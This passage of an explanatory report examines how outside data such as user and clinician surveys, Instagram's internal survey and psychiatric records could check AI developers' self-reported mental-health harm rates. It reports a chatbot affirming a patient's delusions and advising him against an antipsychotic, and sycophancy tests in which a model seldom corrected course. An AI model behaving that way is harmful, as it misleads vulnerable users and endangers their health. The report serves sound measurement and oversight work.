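# Outside data for checking AI developers' self-reported harm rates

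## What developers report about harm, and what an outside check needs

AI developers sometimes publish figures on how often their systems in public use play a part in harm. These *self-reported harm rates* may count harm itself, such as a driverless car operator's crashes per million miles, or only signs of harm, such as the share of a chatbot's users who seem to be in a mental health crisis. The developer usually also decides what counts, runs the software that looks for it, and holds the user numbers. Hospitals, police forces, insurers, regulators and users keep their own records, which can be used to check the developer's figures, although most of these records exist for other purposes and many never mention AI.

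In a post titled *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that around 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It estimated that around 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and that the same share show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI noted that these groups overlap. It also reported that an update to GPT-5, then the model behind ChatGPT, had cut the rate of replies that break OpenAI's guidelines by 65% to 80%, depending on the topic.

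The reported percentages are small, but they represent many people because the user base is large. The technology newsletter Platformer, in *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, multiplied them by 800 million weekly users and got 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million whose conversations suggest plans to harm themselves.

### From conversations to a percentage

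OpenAI starts with written guides, which it calls taxonomies, that list the features of a sensitive conversation and describe good and bad replies. The mental health taxonomy covers psychosis and mania, along with weaker signals such as isolated delusions. OpenAI leaves acute depression to its separate work on suicide and self-harm, so a severely depressed user who never mentions suicide may fall outside all three counts. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, then flags the ChatGPT conversations that fit the taxonomy. Finally, OpenAI divides the number of users with flagged conversations by the total number of people who used ChatGPT that week.

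OpenAI does not state how many conversations it examined, or over which weeks. Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, describes its method in more detail in an appendix. For a 2025 study of how people use Claude, the company drew a random sample of 4,459,238 conversations from the free and Pro versions of its website over 13 days in April. Before that, it ran two pilots on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Staff labeled some of these by hand, compared their labels with Claude's, and rewrote the definitions and instructions until the two sets of labels agreed more than 80% of the time. One pilot sample contained many requests for written content. Anthropic excluded these, which matters because a person can ask for a sad story without being sad.

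The choice of unit also changes the result. OpenAI found signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users but 0.01% of messages. For suicide, the two figures also use different criteria, since 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit indicators, while 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit ones. A weekly rate also isn't enough to work out a yearly one. The share of users showing signs of psychosis or mania over a year would stay at 0.07% if they were the same people every week, but would reach about 3.6% of a stable user base if they were different people each week.

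### Errors in counting rare events

These conversations are hard to count because they are rare, as OpenAI explains in a footnote. *Precision* is the share of flagged conversations that really are unsafe, and *recall* is the share of unsafe conversations that the system flags. To get useful recall, OpenAI writes, it has to tolerate some false positives. It compares this to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The *false-positive rate* is the share of cases without the harm that the system wrongly counts as having it, and when the harm is rare, even a low rate can produce more false alarms than real cases. If one healthy person in 1,000 tests positive, a town of 10,000 with one sick resident will produce about ten false alarms.

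The effect on a figure like 0.07% can be large. The share of users that a system flags is equal to

recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share).

Suppose the system catches half of the real cases and never raises a false alarm. Then 0.07% flagged means that 0.14% of users really show the signs. If it instead catches 80% of real cases but wrongly flags one in every 2,000 other users, the true share is about 0.025%, and about seven in ten flagged users are false alarms. These error rates are invented, but OpenAI's post includes no values for precision or recall and no explanation of whether the estimate is corrected for false positives, so a reader cannot rule out either case. Disclosing the error rates would narrow the range a good deal.

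When harm is counted by user, false flags can add up across a user's messages. If a classifier reads one message at a time and wrongly flags only one harmless message in 100,000, a user who sends 100 messages a week has about a 0.1% chance of being falsely flagged that week, which is more than 0.07%. Heavy users would look more troubled than light users simply because they send more messages. OpenAI has not made public whether its system works this way.

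OpenAI warns that small differences in method can significantly affect the reported numbers, that its estimates may change materially as its taxonomies and methods develop, and that later measurements may not be directly comparable with earlier ones. If it reported next year that the rate of psychotic signs had fallen from 0.07% to 0.05%, the cause could be healthier users, a narrower taxonomy, or a classifier with fewer false alarms. Running the old and new classifiers on the same week of traffic would separate a change in users from a change in method, but only OpenAI can do that.

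### Signs, responses and outcomes

Even a perfect classifier would leave a more basic problem, because "harm" refers to three different things in these discussions. Suppose a user writes that aircraft are following him and putting thoughts into his head, which is close to an example in OpenAI's post. His message is a *sign of distress*. ChatGPT may tell him that no aircraft can do this and suggest that he talk to a doctor or a friend, or it may treat his belief as true, which would be a *bad response*. Whether he then calms down, stops taking his medication or ends up in a hospital is an *outcome*, which may never appear in the chat.

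Each can occur without the others. A user can receive a reply with nothing wrong in it and attempt suicide the same night. A novelist can receive a very bad reply to a character's delusions and come to no harm. Someone may lose a job and a marriage after months of conversations in which no single message looks alarming.

The 0.07% and 0.15% figures count signs of distress. They would be above zero even if ChatGPT had never hurt anybody, because people with psychosis or suicidal thoughts use it too. Platformer cites the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American advocacy group, as reporting that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. This yearly rate for one age group in one country is not directly comparable with OpenAI's weekly rates, but it shows how much distress would be in the data anyway. For the same reason, a safer chatbot might not lower the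 rate of these signs, and could raise it if people in trouble came to trust the chatbot more.

The 65% to 80% figures, by contrast, are for responses. They are relative reductions, and OpenAI does not publish the starting rate in live traffic. A 65% cut could take the rate of undesired responses from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, a tenfold difference in the number of people who receive one. The size of the improvement also depends heavily on how it is measured. For conversations about psychosis and similar symptoms, OpenAI reports a 65% drop in live traffic. On its automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, compliance with the guidelines rose from 27% to 92%, an 89% drop in undesired responses. Clinicians who graded responses found 39% fewer undesired ones, but they compared the update with an older model, GPT-4o, rather than with the previous version of GPT-5.

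The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was good 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. OpenAI reports no agreement rate for identifying warning signs in users, so it is unclear how often two psychiatrists would agree that a given user seems psychotic. Some outside evidence suggests that the model's responses did improve. According to a news investigation, *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an MIT laboratory that had earlier studied heavy ChatGPT users with OpenAI found the new model significantly better in simulated mental health crises.

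Neither kind of figure counts harm to a person. That takes *outcome data*, which are records of what happened to people or property, such as a hospital admission, rather than what a model said. Developers see little of it. In a 2025 study of emotional conversations, Anthropic found that people's messages tend to become more positive during a counseling or coaching chat, and took this as a hint that Claude does not reinforce negative patterns. That may be right, but the tone of someone's last message is weak evidence of how they are doing a week later. Hospital studies start with patients instead. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reported that 61% of "AI psychosis" cases at one medical center involved people in their first episode.

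Companies' responses to flagged conversations also rarely produce outcome data. OpenAI explained in *Helping people when they need it most* that a small team reviews the conversations of users who plan to harm others and may refer imminent threats to the police. At the time of that post, it did not refer self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. That policy is defensible, but it meant that suicidal conversations in OpenAI's logs left no police records to check them against. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm includes procedures for concerns raised through user reports or third-party referrals rather than automated detection, presumably because the company expects its classifier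 to miss some cases.

### What developers have published since October 2025

Platformer hoped that OpenAI would release updated figures within six months or a year, to show whether changes to the model had made the tracked problems less common. OpenAI has since published more about mental health, but its main posts contain no new estimate of how many users show signs of crisis. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, gave a new user count of more than 900 million a week, described tests that simulate long conversations, and reported that a California court had coordinated a number of mental-health lawsuits over ChatGPT into one proceeding. It is unknown whether the old percentages still held, but if they did, 900 million users would mean about 630,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania each week and 1.35 million with signs of suicidal planning. In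 April, the health news site STAT still used the October percentages and a count of 800 million users in *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI’s mental health threat* (2026), and noted that most of the numbers date from before people began to talk to chatbots aloud.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that safe replies had improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, the gains were 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. These figures come from internal tests that OpenAI designed to be hard, not from live traffic. The post also says that ChatGPT can now keep short, temporary notes on earlier safety concerns, so it can interpret a harmless-looking request in light of an alarming one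 from the day before. If OpenAI used the same method to count users at risk, it would probably find people whom a system limited to single conversations had missed, and the rate would rise even if the users had not changed.

Anthropic has published the closest comparable figures, and they also describe responses. Its December 2025 post *Protecting the well-being of our users* reports that its three newest models responded appropriately to single messages with a clear risk of suicide or self-harm between 98.6% and 99.3% of the time. In longer simulated conversations, the rate was 86% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the models took over real conversations that older versions of Claude had sometimes handled badly, the rates were 91% and 73% for Opus and Sonnet respectively. In a similar test of sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, Opus 4.5 corrected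 course in only 10% of cases. Results for one model therefore range from 99% to 10% depending on the test, and any one of them alone would badly mislead a reader. The suicide and self-harm tests also left out the standing instructions that Claude receives on Anthropic's website, so they measure the model more than the product. On that website, Anthropic runs a classifier that shows a banner with crisis resources when a conversation touches on suicide. Anthropic could presumably count how many users see the banner each week, but the post doesn't give that number.

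OpenAI has mostly reported on how teenagers use ChatGPT. In July, OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reported that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a single week. That figure doesn't show how much the same teenagers also use it for other things. The company's first report on teen use followed in October. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story, fewer than 2% of teenagers interact with the chatbot for more than three hours straight, and in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or left within five minutes. The story mentions no rate of distress or harm. It is also unclear whether the reminders had any effect, since many conversations would have ended within five minutes anyway. A comparison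 with similar teenagers who saw no reminder would show whether they did.

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, called some of OpenAI's safety commitments important and asked for evidence that they work. Their organization, the nonprofit Common Sense Media, then looked for that evidence. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* draws on more than 4,000 test prompts from before and after the launch. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no alert reached the parent. Geo News reported OpenAI's reply that the links and alerts can take hours to activate and that much of the testing may have finished before then. Common Sense Media answered that some of its accounts had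 been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

Common Sense Media cannot determine the timing, but OpenAI probably could from its logs. The test's independence is very valuable, but like OpenAI's own evaluations, the test measures how the product behaves, not how many real teenagers were harmed.

### Six questions for any source

An outside check therefore needs more than independence from the developer. The table lists questions to ask about any record that might be used to check a developer's figure, along with the term for each question. The examples are hypothetical.

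| Question | Term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls it? | *Outside source*: a record whose collection, definition and publication the developer does not control | A coroner's file on a death qualifies; a developer's log of flagged chats does not |
| What does it cover? | *Coverage*: the share of real harmful events that the source records | Chatbots contribute to 100 hospital admissions and the notes mention this in 10, so coverage is 10% |
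| How late is it? | *Lag*: the time between a harmful event and its appearance in usable data | A patient falls ill in March, and the study that counts her comes out a year later |
| How does it mislead? | *Ascertainment bias*: distortion that arises because people notice and record some events more readily than others | After a run of news stories doctors begin to ask about chatbots, and recorded cases rise although no more people are ill |
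| Does it name the product? | *Attribution*: establishing that an AI system, and which product and version, contributed to an event | A nurse writes "talks to AI all night", which identifies no product and does not show that the chats made the patient worse |
| What is the count out of? | *Numerator and denominator*: the harmful events, and the users, messages, miles or patients among whom someone counted them | Thirty crashes in one million miles and thirty in 100 million are very different safety records |

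OpenAI's own data do fairly well on this list. The company can search its traffic within days, and it knows which model version wrote each reply and how many active users it has. No hospital or police force can match that. But OpenAI controls the data, and they cover only what happens in the chat. A death certificate has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It establishes that someone died, but it will almost never name a chatbot or come with a count of the people who used one.

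The two kinds of record also have to describe the same thing to be comparable. OpenAI's rates cover a week of ChatGPT users worldwide, while a hospital might count a year of admissions from one city, across every chatbot its patients used. To compare them, a researcher has to estimate how many people in the city use ChatGPT, what share of those in crisis reach a hospital, and how often the staff ask about AI. An error in any of these estimates can be larger than the difference the researcher is testing for.

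That is why an outside check needs *triangulation*, which means testing one claim against several sources whose errors have different causes. Suppose OpenAI announced that signs of suicidal planning among its users had halved. A new classifier alone could produce that result, but it could not change what users report in surveys or how many patients mention ChatGPT to a psychiatrist. The claim would be much more credible if the survey and psychiatric figures also fell, even if both sources had poor coverage. If those figures stayed flat, the classifier would be the first thing to check.

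## Surveys of users and the public

A person who follows bad medical advice from a chatbot and recovers slowly at home leaves no hospital record and probably files no complaint. Researchers have to survey people to count cases like this. In a *probability sample*, they choose respondents at random from the whole population, so that everyone has a known chance of selection. A few thousand answers then give an estimate for a whole country, with a calculable margin of error. Voluntary reports can't provide such an estimate, because nobody knows how many other people had the same experience and didn't report it. NASA once surveyed airline pilots to count safety problems that they had not reported.

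Much chatbot use is known only to the user. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of young Americans. Of 1,009 respondents, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, which corresponds to about 8.2 million people, according to a summary in the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2026). Most of the adolescents had not disclosed it. If one of them later sees a doctor for depression and never brings up the chatbot, the doctor can't record it in the notes. Among those who had asked for advice, 91.7% rated it somewhat or very helpful, but that is weak evidence of safety, because someone whom a chatbot has talked out of taking medication may be very pleased with the advice.

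### A count of users that does not come from the developer

Surveys can also supply the denominator for a harm rate. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization that recruits its panel at random. About half of adults (49%) use AI chatbots, and 24% use them daily. By product, 44% of adults use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok, 6% Claude and 3% Character.ai, an app for talking with invented characters. One in ten adults uses chatbots for emotional support, and 4% for companionship.

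The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so Pew's 44% means close to 120 million ChatGPT users. A researcher could divide a national count of harmed adults by that number to get a rate without needing data from OpenAI. Pew counts people, while companies usually start from accounts, and one person may have two accounts or share one with a family.

Pew's figures can't confirm OpenAI's count of 900 million weekly users because they cover only American adults who "ever use" ChatGPT, some of whom may open it twice a year. The two would be directly comparable if Pew asked about use in the past week and OpenAI published a weekly figure for American adults.

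The estimates are also much more precise for large products than for small ones. For ChatGPT, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, assuming the panel is equivalent to a simple random sample. Character.ai's 3% represents only about 150 respondents, and its true user base could easily be a sixth larger or smaller than estimated. A problem that affected 1% of those respondents would appear only once or twice.

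Question wording matters more than sampling error in these surveys. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese), based on a survey by the polling company Gallup, reports that about 70% of US adults had used "an AI tool or chatbot" for any purpose by late 2025. A few months later, Pew found 49%. The gap is more likely to come from the questions than from a fall in use, since Gallup asked about a broader category and about any past use. For the same number of harms, the rate per user would be 30% lower with Gallup's figure as the denominator than with Pew's. Pew also changed its own wording in 2026, so some of the apparent rise in chatbot use from 33% in 2024 to 49% may come from the new question.

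### Questions about harm that people experienced

Most surveys from 2025 and 2026 ask people for their opinions about AI, and few ask whether it has harmed them. In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults whether chatbots help or hurt people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress (*Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, 2026). For stress, 29% said chatbots mostly hurt and 22% said they mostly help. About three in ten were unsure, which is reasonable because the question was about other people. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 Americans hypothetical scenarios, most of them about a fictional chatbot, to learn which failures people are aware of. Such studies can guide education and policy, but the answers could change after a month of bad news even if no more users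 were harmed.

Gallup and West Health, a nonprofit group, came closer to counting harm when they surveyed more than 5,500 adults between October and December 2025. Among those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 11% said it had given them information or advice they believed was unsafe, and 14% said what they learned had led them to skip a visit to a doctor or other provider. Both figures reflect respondents' own experience, but neither quite measures harm. People who recognize unsafe advice are probably the least likely to follow it, and people who don't recognize it won't report it. Some of the skipped visits may have been unnecessary, and 19% of AI health users said AI had helped them avoid unneeded tests or procedures.

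Gallup projects that the 14% represents about 14 million adults. That would mean about 100 million recent users, more than a third of all adults, but only 25% of adults told Gallup they had ever used AI for health information. With 25% as the base, the projection would be about 9 million. Raynes and Maese don't explain the difference, so the percentage is safer to cite than the headcount. Neither result can be attributed to a single product, because 61% of these users had used general chatbots such as ChatGPT or Copilot, 55% had used AI built into web searches, and many had evidently used both.

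*AI Listens Better Than Your Doctor (But Could Make You Feel Worse)* (Martin, 2026) cites research by the marketing site Exploding Topics in which one in four people had experienced a "serious problem" as a result of following AI health advice. That is more than twice Gallup's figure, even though Gallup's criterion is milder, since advice can be unsafe without causing any problem. Gallup's result deserves more weight because its sample is nationally representative.

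In Pew's February survey, 7% of adults said that using chatbots hurts their relationships, and 5% said that it hurts their happiness. Only about half of adults use chatbots, so these figures represent roughly one in seven users and one in ten users. They combine answers of "a little" and "a lot", and similar shares of adults reported a benefit (6% for relationships and 8% for happiness). Respondents also have to judge the cause themselves, which can be difficult. For example, a lonely man who talks to a chatbot every evening can't easily tell whether it is keeping him from his friends or making up for their absence.

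### What clinicians report about their patients

Patients often don't recognize their own delusions, so it makes sense to survey the people who treat them. In April 2026, the American Psychological Association emailed a random sample of licensed psychologists and received 1,242 responses, a completion rate of about 6%. Epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026) reports that more than three-quarters had patients who discussed using AI for mental health. PsyPost's *Psychologists warn of a sycophancy trap as patients increasingly turn to AI* reports that, among psychologists whose patients had ongoing relationships with chatbots, 36% had noticed some dependency on a chatbot and 15% had noticed distorted thinking or delusions connected with one. In the same group, 68% had seen patients feel supported or validated, and 41% had patients who used chatbots to reinforce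 healthy coping skills.

The 15% is a share of psychologists, and the share of patients affected could be far smaller. If each psychologist treats 50 patients and cases are spread randomly across psychologists, 15% of psychologists will have at least one case even if only about one patient in 300 is affected. If each treats 100 patients, the same result requires only about one affected patient in 600.

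The low completion rate may also inflate the 15% figure, because a psychologist who has just treated someone with chatbot-related delusions has more reason than most to fill in a questionnaire about chatbots. In the extreme case where none of the psychologists who ignored the email had seen such a patient, the figure would fall to about 1%. The true share is very likely between the two, but the survey can't narrow the range.

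Two other professional surveys are even less useful for this purpose. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* describes 97 responses from members of a society with a special interest in the subject, a third of whom had met patients who use AI for mental health. The American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026) covers more than 2,000 psychiatrists, but the main results are about their own use of AI and their worries. For example, 80% were concerned that mental health professionals lack training in it. It would be more helpful to ask each clinician how many patients they saw last month and for how many of them a chatbot seemed to make things worse. Those two numbers would give a rate per patient, which none of the three surveys provides.

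### Instagram's survey and Meta's published figures

The best example of what a harm survey can do comes from social media. In the summer of 2021, researchers at Meta's Instagram surveyed the platform's own users in the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) survey. The method is described in an internal slide deck, Meta (2024), which became public as an exhibit in a lawsuit in New Mexico.

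Many people abandon long questionnaires, so the researchers asked each respondent about five issues, chosen at random from a list of 22 that ranged from bullying and self-harm to app crashes. Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded* puts the total at 270,000 responses, so on average about 60,000 people would have answered each question. One question was "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" Respondents could answer yes, during the last seven days; yes, but longer ago; or no. The short period limits how much people have to remember. The middle option also helps because people tend to remember a memorable event as more recent than it was, and this option lets them report an older event without placing it in the last seven days.

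If someone reported any of the five issues, the system picked one and asked where on Instagram it had happened, how often, how the person had felt and what they had done about it. Meta then used its own logs, which outside pollsters don't have, to link the answers to data such as the person's country and time spent in the app.

Meta also surveyed a *holdout group* of users who had not received the changes that Instagram's well-being teams made in the first half of 2021. Comparing their answers with those of other users showed whether the changes had worked, which a survey of ordinary users alone cannot do. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect a one-percentage-point difference. They found that the changes had reduced reports of disturbing violent images and of difficulty posting, but that more users were concerned about how Instagram might use their data. An AI developer could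 test a safety update the same way by asking users with and without it about their past week.

In the past seven days, 51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one issue. Each respondent was asked about at most five of the 22 issues, so the share who had experienced at least one of the 22 must be higher. The list includes frozen screens and too many ads, so this figure does not measure serious harm. The results by age are incomplete because age was the last question and only 67.5% of respondents reached it.

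Bejar (2023), in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, told a US Senate subcommittee that 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous seven days, a result that drew public attention. Bejar, a former director of engineering at Facebook and later a consultant to Instagram's well-being team, had emailed the company's leaders about the research in October 2021. His testimony also shows that few bad experiences reach a company's complaint system. In surveys, about 51% of users reported a bad experience each week, but only 1% of them reported the offending content to Instagram, and only 2% of those reports led to its removal. Out of a million users with a bad experience, that is 10,000 reports and 200 removals.

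The 13% is a revision of the research team's first figure, 24.4%, and Bejar doesn't explain what changed. Other early figures seem to have fallen too. He cites an initial figure of 21.8% for 13- to 15-year-olds who were targets of bullying, while the later slides give 14.4% for boys and 8.6% for girls. Decisions about cleaning and weighting the data may have cut the estimates roughly in half, even with a very large sample.

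Meta's public figures look very different. Its main measure is *prevalence*, the estimated share of content views that are of rule-breaking material. In the second quarter of 2026, prevalence was 0.14% to 0.15% for violent and graphic content on Instagram and 0.07% to 0.08% for adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

Part of the gap arises because surveys count people, while prevalence counts posts. Suppose a user looks at 1,000 posts a week and one post in 1,000 breaks the rules. If the bad posts are spread at random, about 63% of such users will see at least one that week. A prevalence of 0.1% is therefore compatible with a survey in which most people report a bad experience. OpenAI's rates for users and messages differ for the same reason.

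The rest is a matter of definition, since an experience can be distressing without breaking any rule. Bejar testified that during his earlier years at Facebook, well over 90% of reported issues did not technically violate company policy, and that in half of the cases teenagers rated as most intense, the content looked harmless to an outside observer. Unwanted sexual advances are also hard to find by sampling posts, since 68.6% of them happened in direct messages, according to the slides.

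Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the survey covered users worldwide and did not precisely define unwanted advances, according to the Wall Street Journal's *His job was to make Instagram safe* (2023). In the same article, Bejar argued that the gap showed Meta's own definitions were flawed. After his testimony, Meta described such "user perception surveys" as one part of its safety work and said they had led to new features, including warnings before users post hurtful comments, according to The Record's *Meta whistleblower testimony adds fuel to push for online kids safety bill*.

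Stone's point is correct, and it matters when comparing the 13% with another survey. But it does little to support the low prevalence figures as a measure of what teenagers experience, because only the person who receives an advance can say whether it was unwanted. Across all ages, 93.8% of the advances came from people the respondent didn't know, so the result doesn't appear to be a count of clumsy advances from classmates.

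Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, went further in a 2025 deposition and called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic", according to The Star's *Meta survey found 19% of young teen Instagram users saw unwanted nude* (2026). The court filing that included his deposition also showed that 19% of users aged 13 to 15 had told Meta they saw unwanted nudity or sexual images on Instagram. Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026) reports that Stone dated that survey to 2021, so it was probably BEEF. Mosseri also testified that Meta does not generally share survey results.

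Meta's BEEF survey should not count as an outside source, because Meta wrote the questions, chose the sample, held the data and kept the results to itself. The public learned of the 13% figure from a whistleblower more than two years later, and of the method through litigation. An AI developer could run an equally good survey without anyone outside the company knowing. Bejar proposed requiring companies to run such surveys and publish the results.

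Independent researchers have begun to run their own surveys. In *Measurement of American adolescents' experiences of online harms*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026) surveyed a probability sample of 482 Americans aged 13 to 17 about their experiences over the past four weeks on 20 platforms, including text messages and email. Unwanted sexual images had been seen by 13.5% online and 2.0% offline, and content that encourages self-harm by 9.6% online and 5.1% offline. The offline comparison is valuable because it doesn't always count against the platforms. In an interview by Medzerian (2026), *Risks faced by teens online vary by platform, study shows*, a co-author explains that more teenagers had been bullied in person than on any one platform.

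The 13.5% figure comes from 482 respondents, so its margin of error is about three percentage points, and results for a single platform's users are less precise. In *What if Social Media Companies Competed on Safety, Like Car Companies?*, Haidt, Hancock and Lim (2026) want to make this a regular survey. Haidt and Hancock disagree about how much social media harms teenagers, but they agree that the companies keep most of the relevant data to themselves. Adding ChatGPT and Character.ai to a regular survey would provide much of the outside data that is missing for AI.

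### False positives when the harm is rare

Even a well-designed independent survey could not check a figure as small as OpenAI's 0.07% of weekly users with signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose 10,000 ChatGPT users answer a question about such symptoms, and 7 of them (0.07%) had symptoms that week. Some of the other 9,993 will also say yes because they misread the question, click carelessly, think it is funny or remember something from last year. If only 0.5% do so, that adds about 50 false cases. The survey will then show 57 cases, or 0.57%, about eight times the true rate.

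Epidemiologists have a standard correction for this, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of affected people who answer yes. *Specificity* is 1 minus the false-positive rate, or 99.5% in this example. The numerator subtracts the false positives, and the denominator adjusts for the real cases that the question missed.

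If every affected person answers yes, the sensitivity is 1, and the corrected rate is (0.0057 + 0.995 − 1) / (1 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.0007, or 0.07%. This is correct only because the example assumes that the false-positive rate is exactly 0.5%. With the same 57 cases, an assumed rate of 0.4% gives a corrected figure of 0.17%, more than twice the true rate, and an assumed rate of 0.6% gives −0.03%, which is impossible.

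Researchers could try to measure the false-positive rate by asking the same question of people they know are unaffected, but they would need about 480,000 of them to measure it to within 0.02 percentage points. Chance adds a second error. A survey that expects 57 cases will often find anywhere from 42 to 72, which gives a rate between −0.08% and 0.22% after correction for false positives. A larger sample reduces the error from chance but not the error from false positives, since a million respondents would produce 700 true cases and about 5,000 false ones.

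Changes in the rate are also hard to detect, even if the false-positive rate stays the same from year to year and so cancels out when researchers compare two surveys. If the true rate fell by half, from 0.07% to 0.035%, the number of positive responses in a sample of 10,000 would drop from about 57 to 53 or 54, a difference that could easily arise by chance. To detect the fall reliably, each survey would need around 700,000 respondents.

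The problem shrinks quickly as the harm becomes more common. The table is based on the same 10,000 respondents and 0.5% false-positive rate, and on the assumption that everyone affected answers yes.

| True rate | True cases | False cases | Share of "yes" answers that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 7 | 50 | 12% |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| 5% | 500 | 48 | 91% |
| 13% | 1,300 | 44 | 97% |

Surveys are therefore a good way to measure harms that affect at least several percent of the people asked. In the surveys above, unsafe health advice, skipped medical visits, damage to relationships, dependency and unwanted sexual content all seem common enough. For harms that affect around 1%, a survey can still give a rough figure if there is good evidence about false positives.

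Researchers can move some harms into this range by asking about the past year instead of the past week, though this makes the answers somewhat less accurate, or by surveying a group at higher risk, such as the one adult in ten who uses chatbots for emotional support. They can also have a clinician interview everyone who answers yes. In the example, this would take only 57 interviews and remove most of the false cases.

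Interviews can't make up for the people a survey misses. Someone in the middle of a psychotic episode may not respond, or may sincerely answer no, and people who have died by suicide are never in the sample. For these outcomes, researchers have to start from hospital and coroners' records.

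## Hospital and psychiatric records

Psychiatric hospitals keep detailed notes on what their patients believed, how they slept and which drugs they had taken. Research teams in Denmark and Tennessee have searched such notes for mentions of chatbots. Both found patients whom a chatbot seems to have harmed, but neither could tell how many other cases were missing from the notes.

### From a conversation to a searchable note

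*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history who took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a party. Over the next week he slept very little and talked at length with ChatGPT, before his partner and a friend took him to a London emergency department. He believed that drugs and AI had perfected his brain. ChatGPT had affirmed his "spiritual awakening", and he refused an antipsychotic drug partly because of its advice. Doctors detained him for assessment, and staff wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan.

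A researcher could find this man by searching the hospital's notes for "ChatGPT", but only because he reached a hospital, he and his partner talked about the chatbot, and the staff wrote down its name. In many other cases, the chatbot's name probably never gets into a hospital's notes.

Hospital and psychiatric records miss people who never see a clinician. In the survey of young Americans by McBain and colleagues, only 54 of the 184 respondents who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had also talked to a physician about their mental health in the past six months. The records probably miss a smaller share of severe harms, since someone with florid delusions is more likely to be treated than someone who is sad or stressed.

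Those who do see a clinician may not mention the chatbot. In the same survey, 63.3% of the young people who had asked for such advice had told nobody, and 16.4% had told a trusted adult, a category that included parents, teachers and physicians. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a survey of Belgian psychology students, 35 of the 42 chatbot users who were or had been in therapy had not told their therapist. Half of the 42 had already finished therapy, some perhaps before they ever used a chatbot, so the figure may overstate how much patients hold back. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review from August 2026, points out that patients who mention using a chatbot may still leave out what they told it.

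Psychosis makes disclosure even harder. A researcher interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) said that people are not coming to the hospital and blaming AI for their illness, and that AI very rarely sets off psychosis by itself. The second claim may be right, but what patients say about the cause is weak evidence for it, because a patient who thinks a chatbot has shown him the truth has no reason to report it as a cause of illness.

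The clinician then has to mention the chatbot in the patient's record. Hospitals record even their own errors incompletely, and a patient's phone habits are much further from their main concerns. Finally, the search has to include the words the clinician used.

These losses multiply. Suppose chatbots seriously worsen the mental health of 1,000 people in a region. Half of them reach psychiatric care, a fifth of those mention the chatbot, clinicians record half of the mentions, and the search finds 80% of the resulting notes. The researchers will then count 40 cases, a coverage of 4%. If news stories double the share of patients who mention chatbots, the count will rise to 80. These shares are invented, and for real hospitals most of them are unknown.

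### The Danish study

Researchers led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched psychiatric records from the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants. The records contained 10.7 million notes on all 53,974 patients who had contact with the region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten variant spellings of each suggested by ChatGPT, such as "chatbox" and "Chat GTP". The search would miss notes that mentioned only "AI" or another product.

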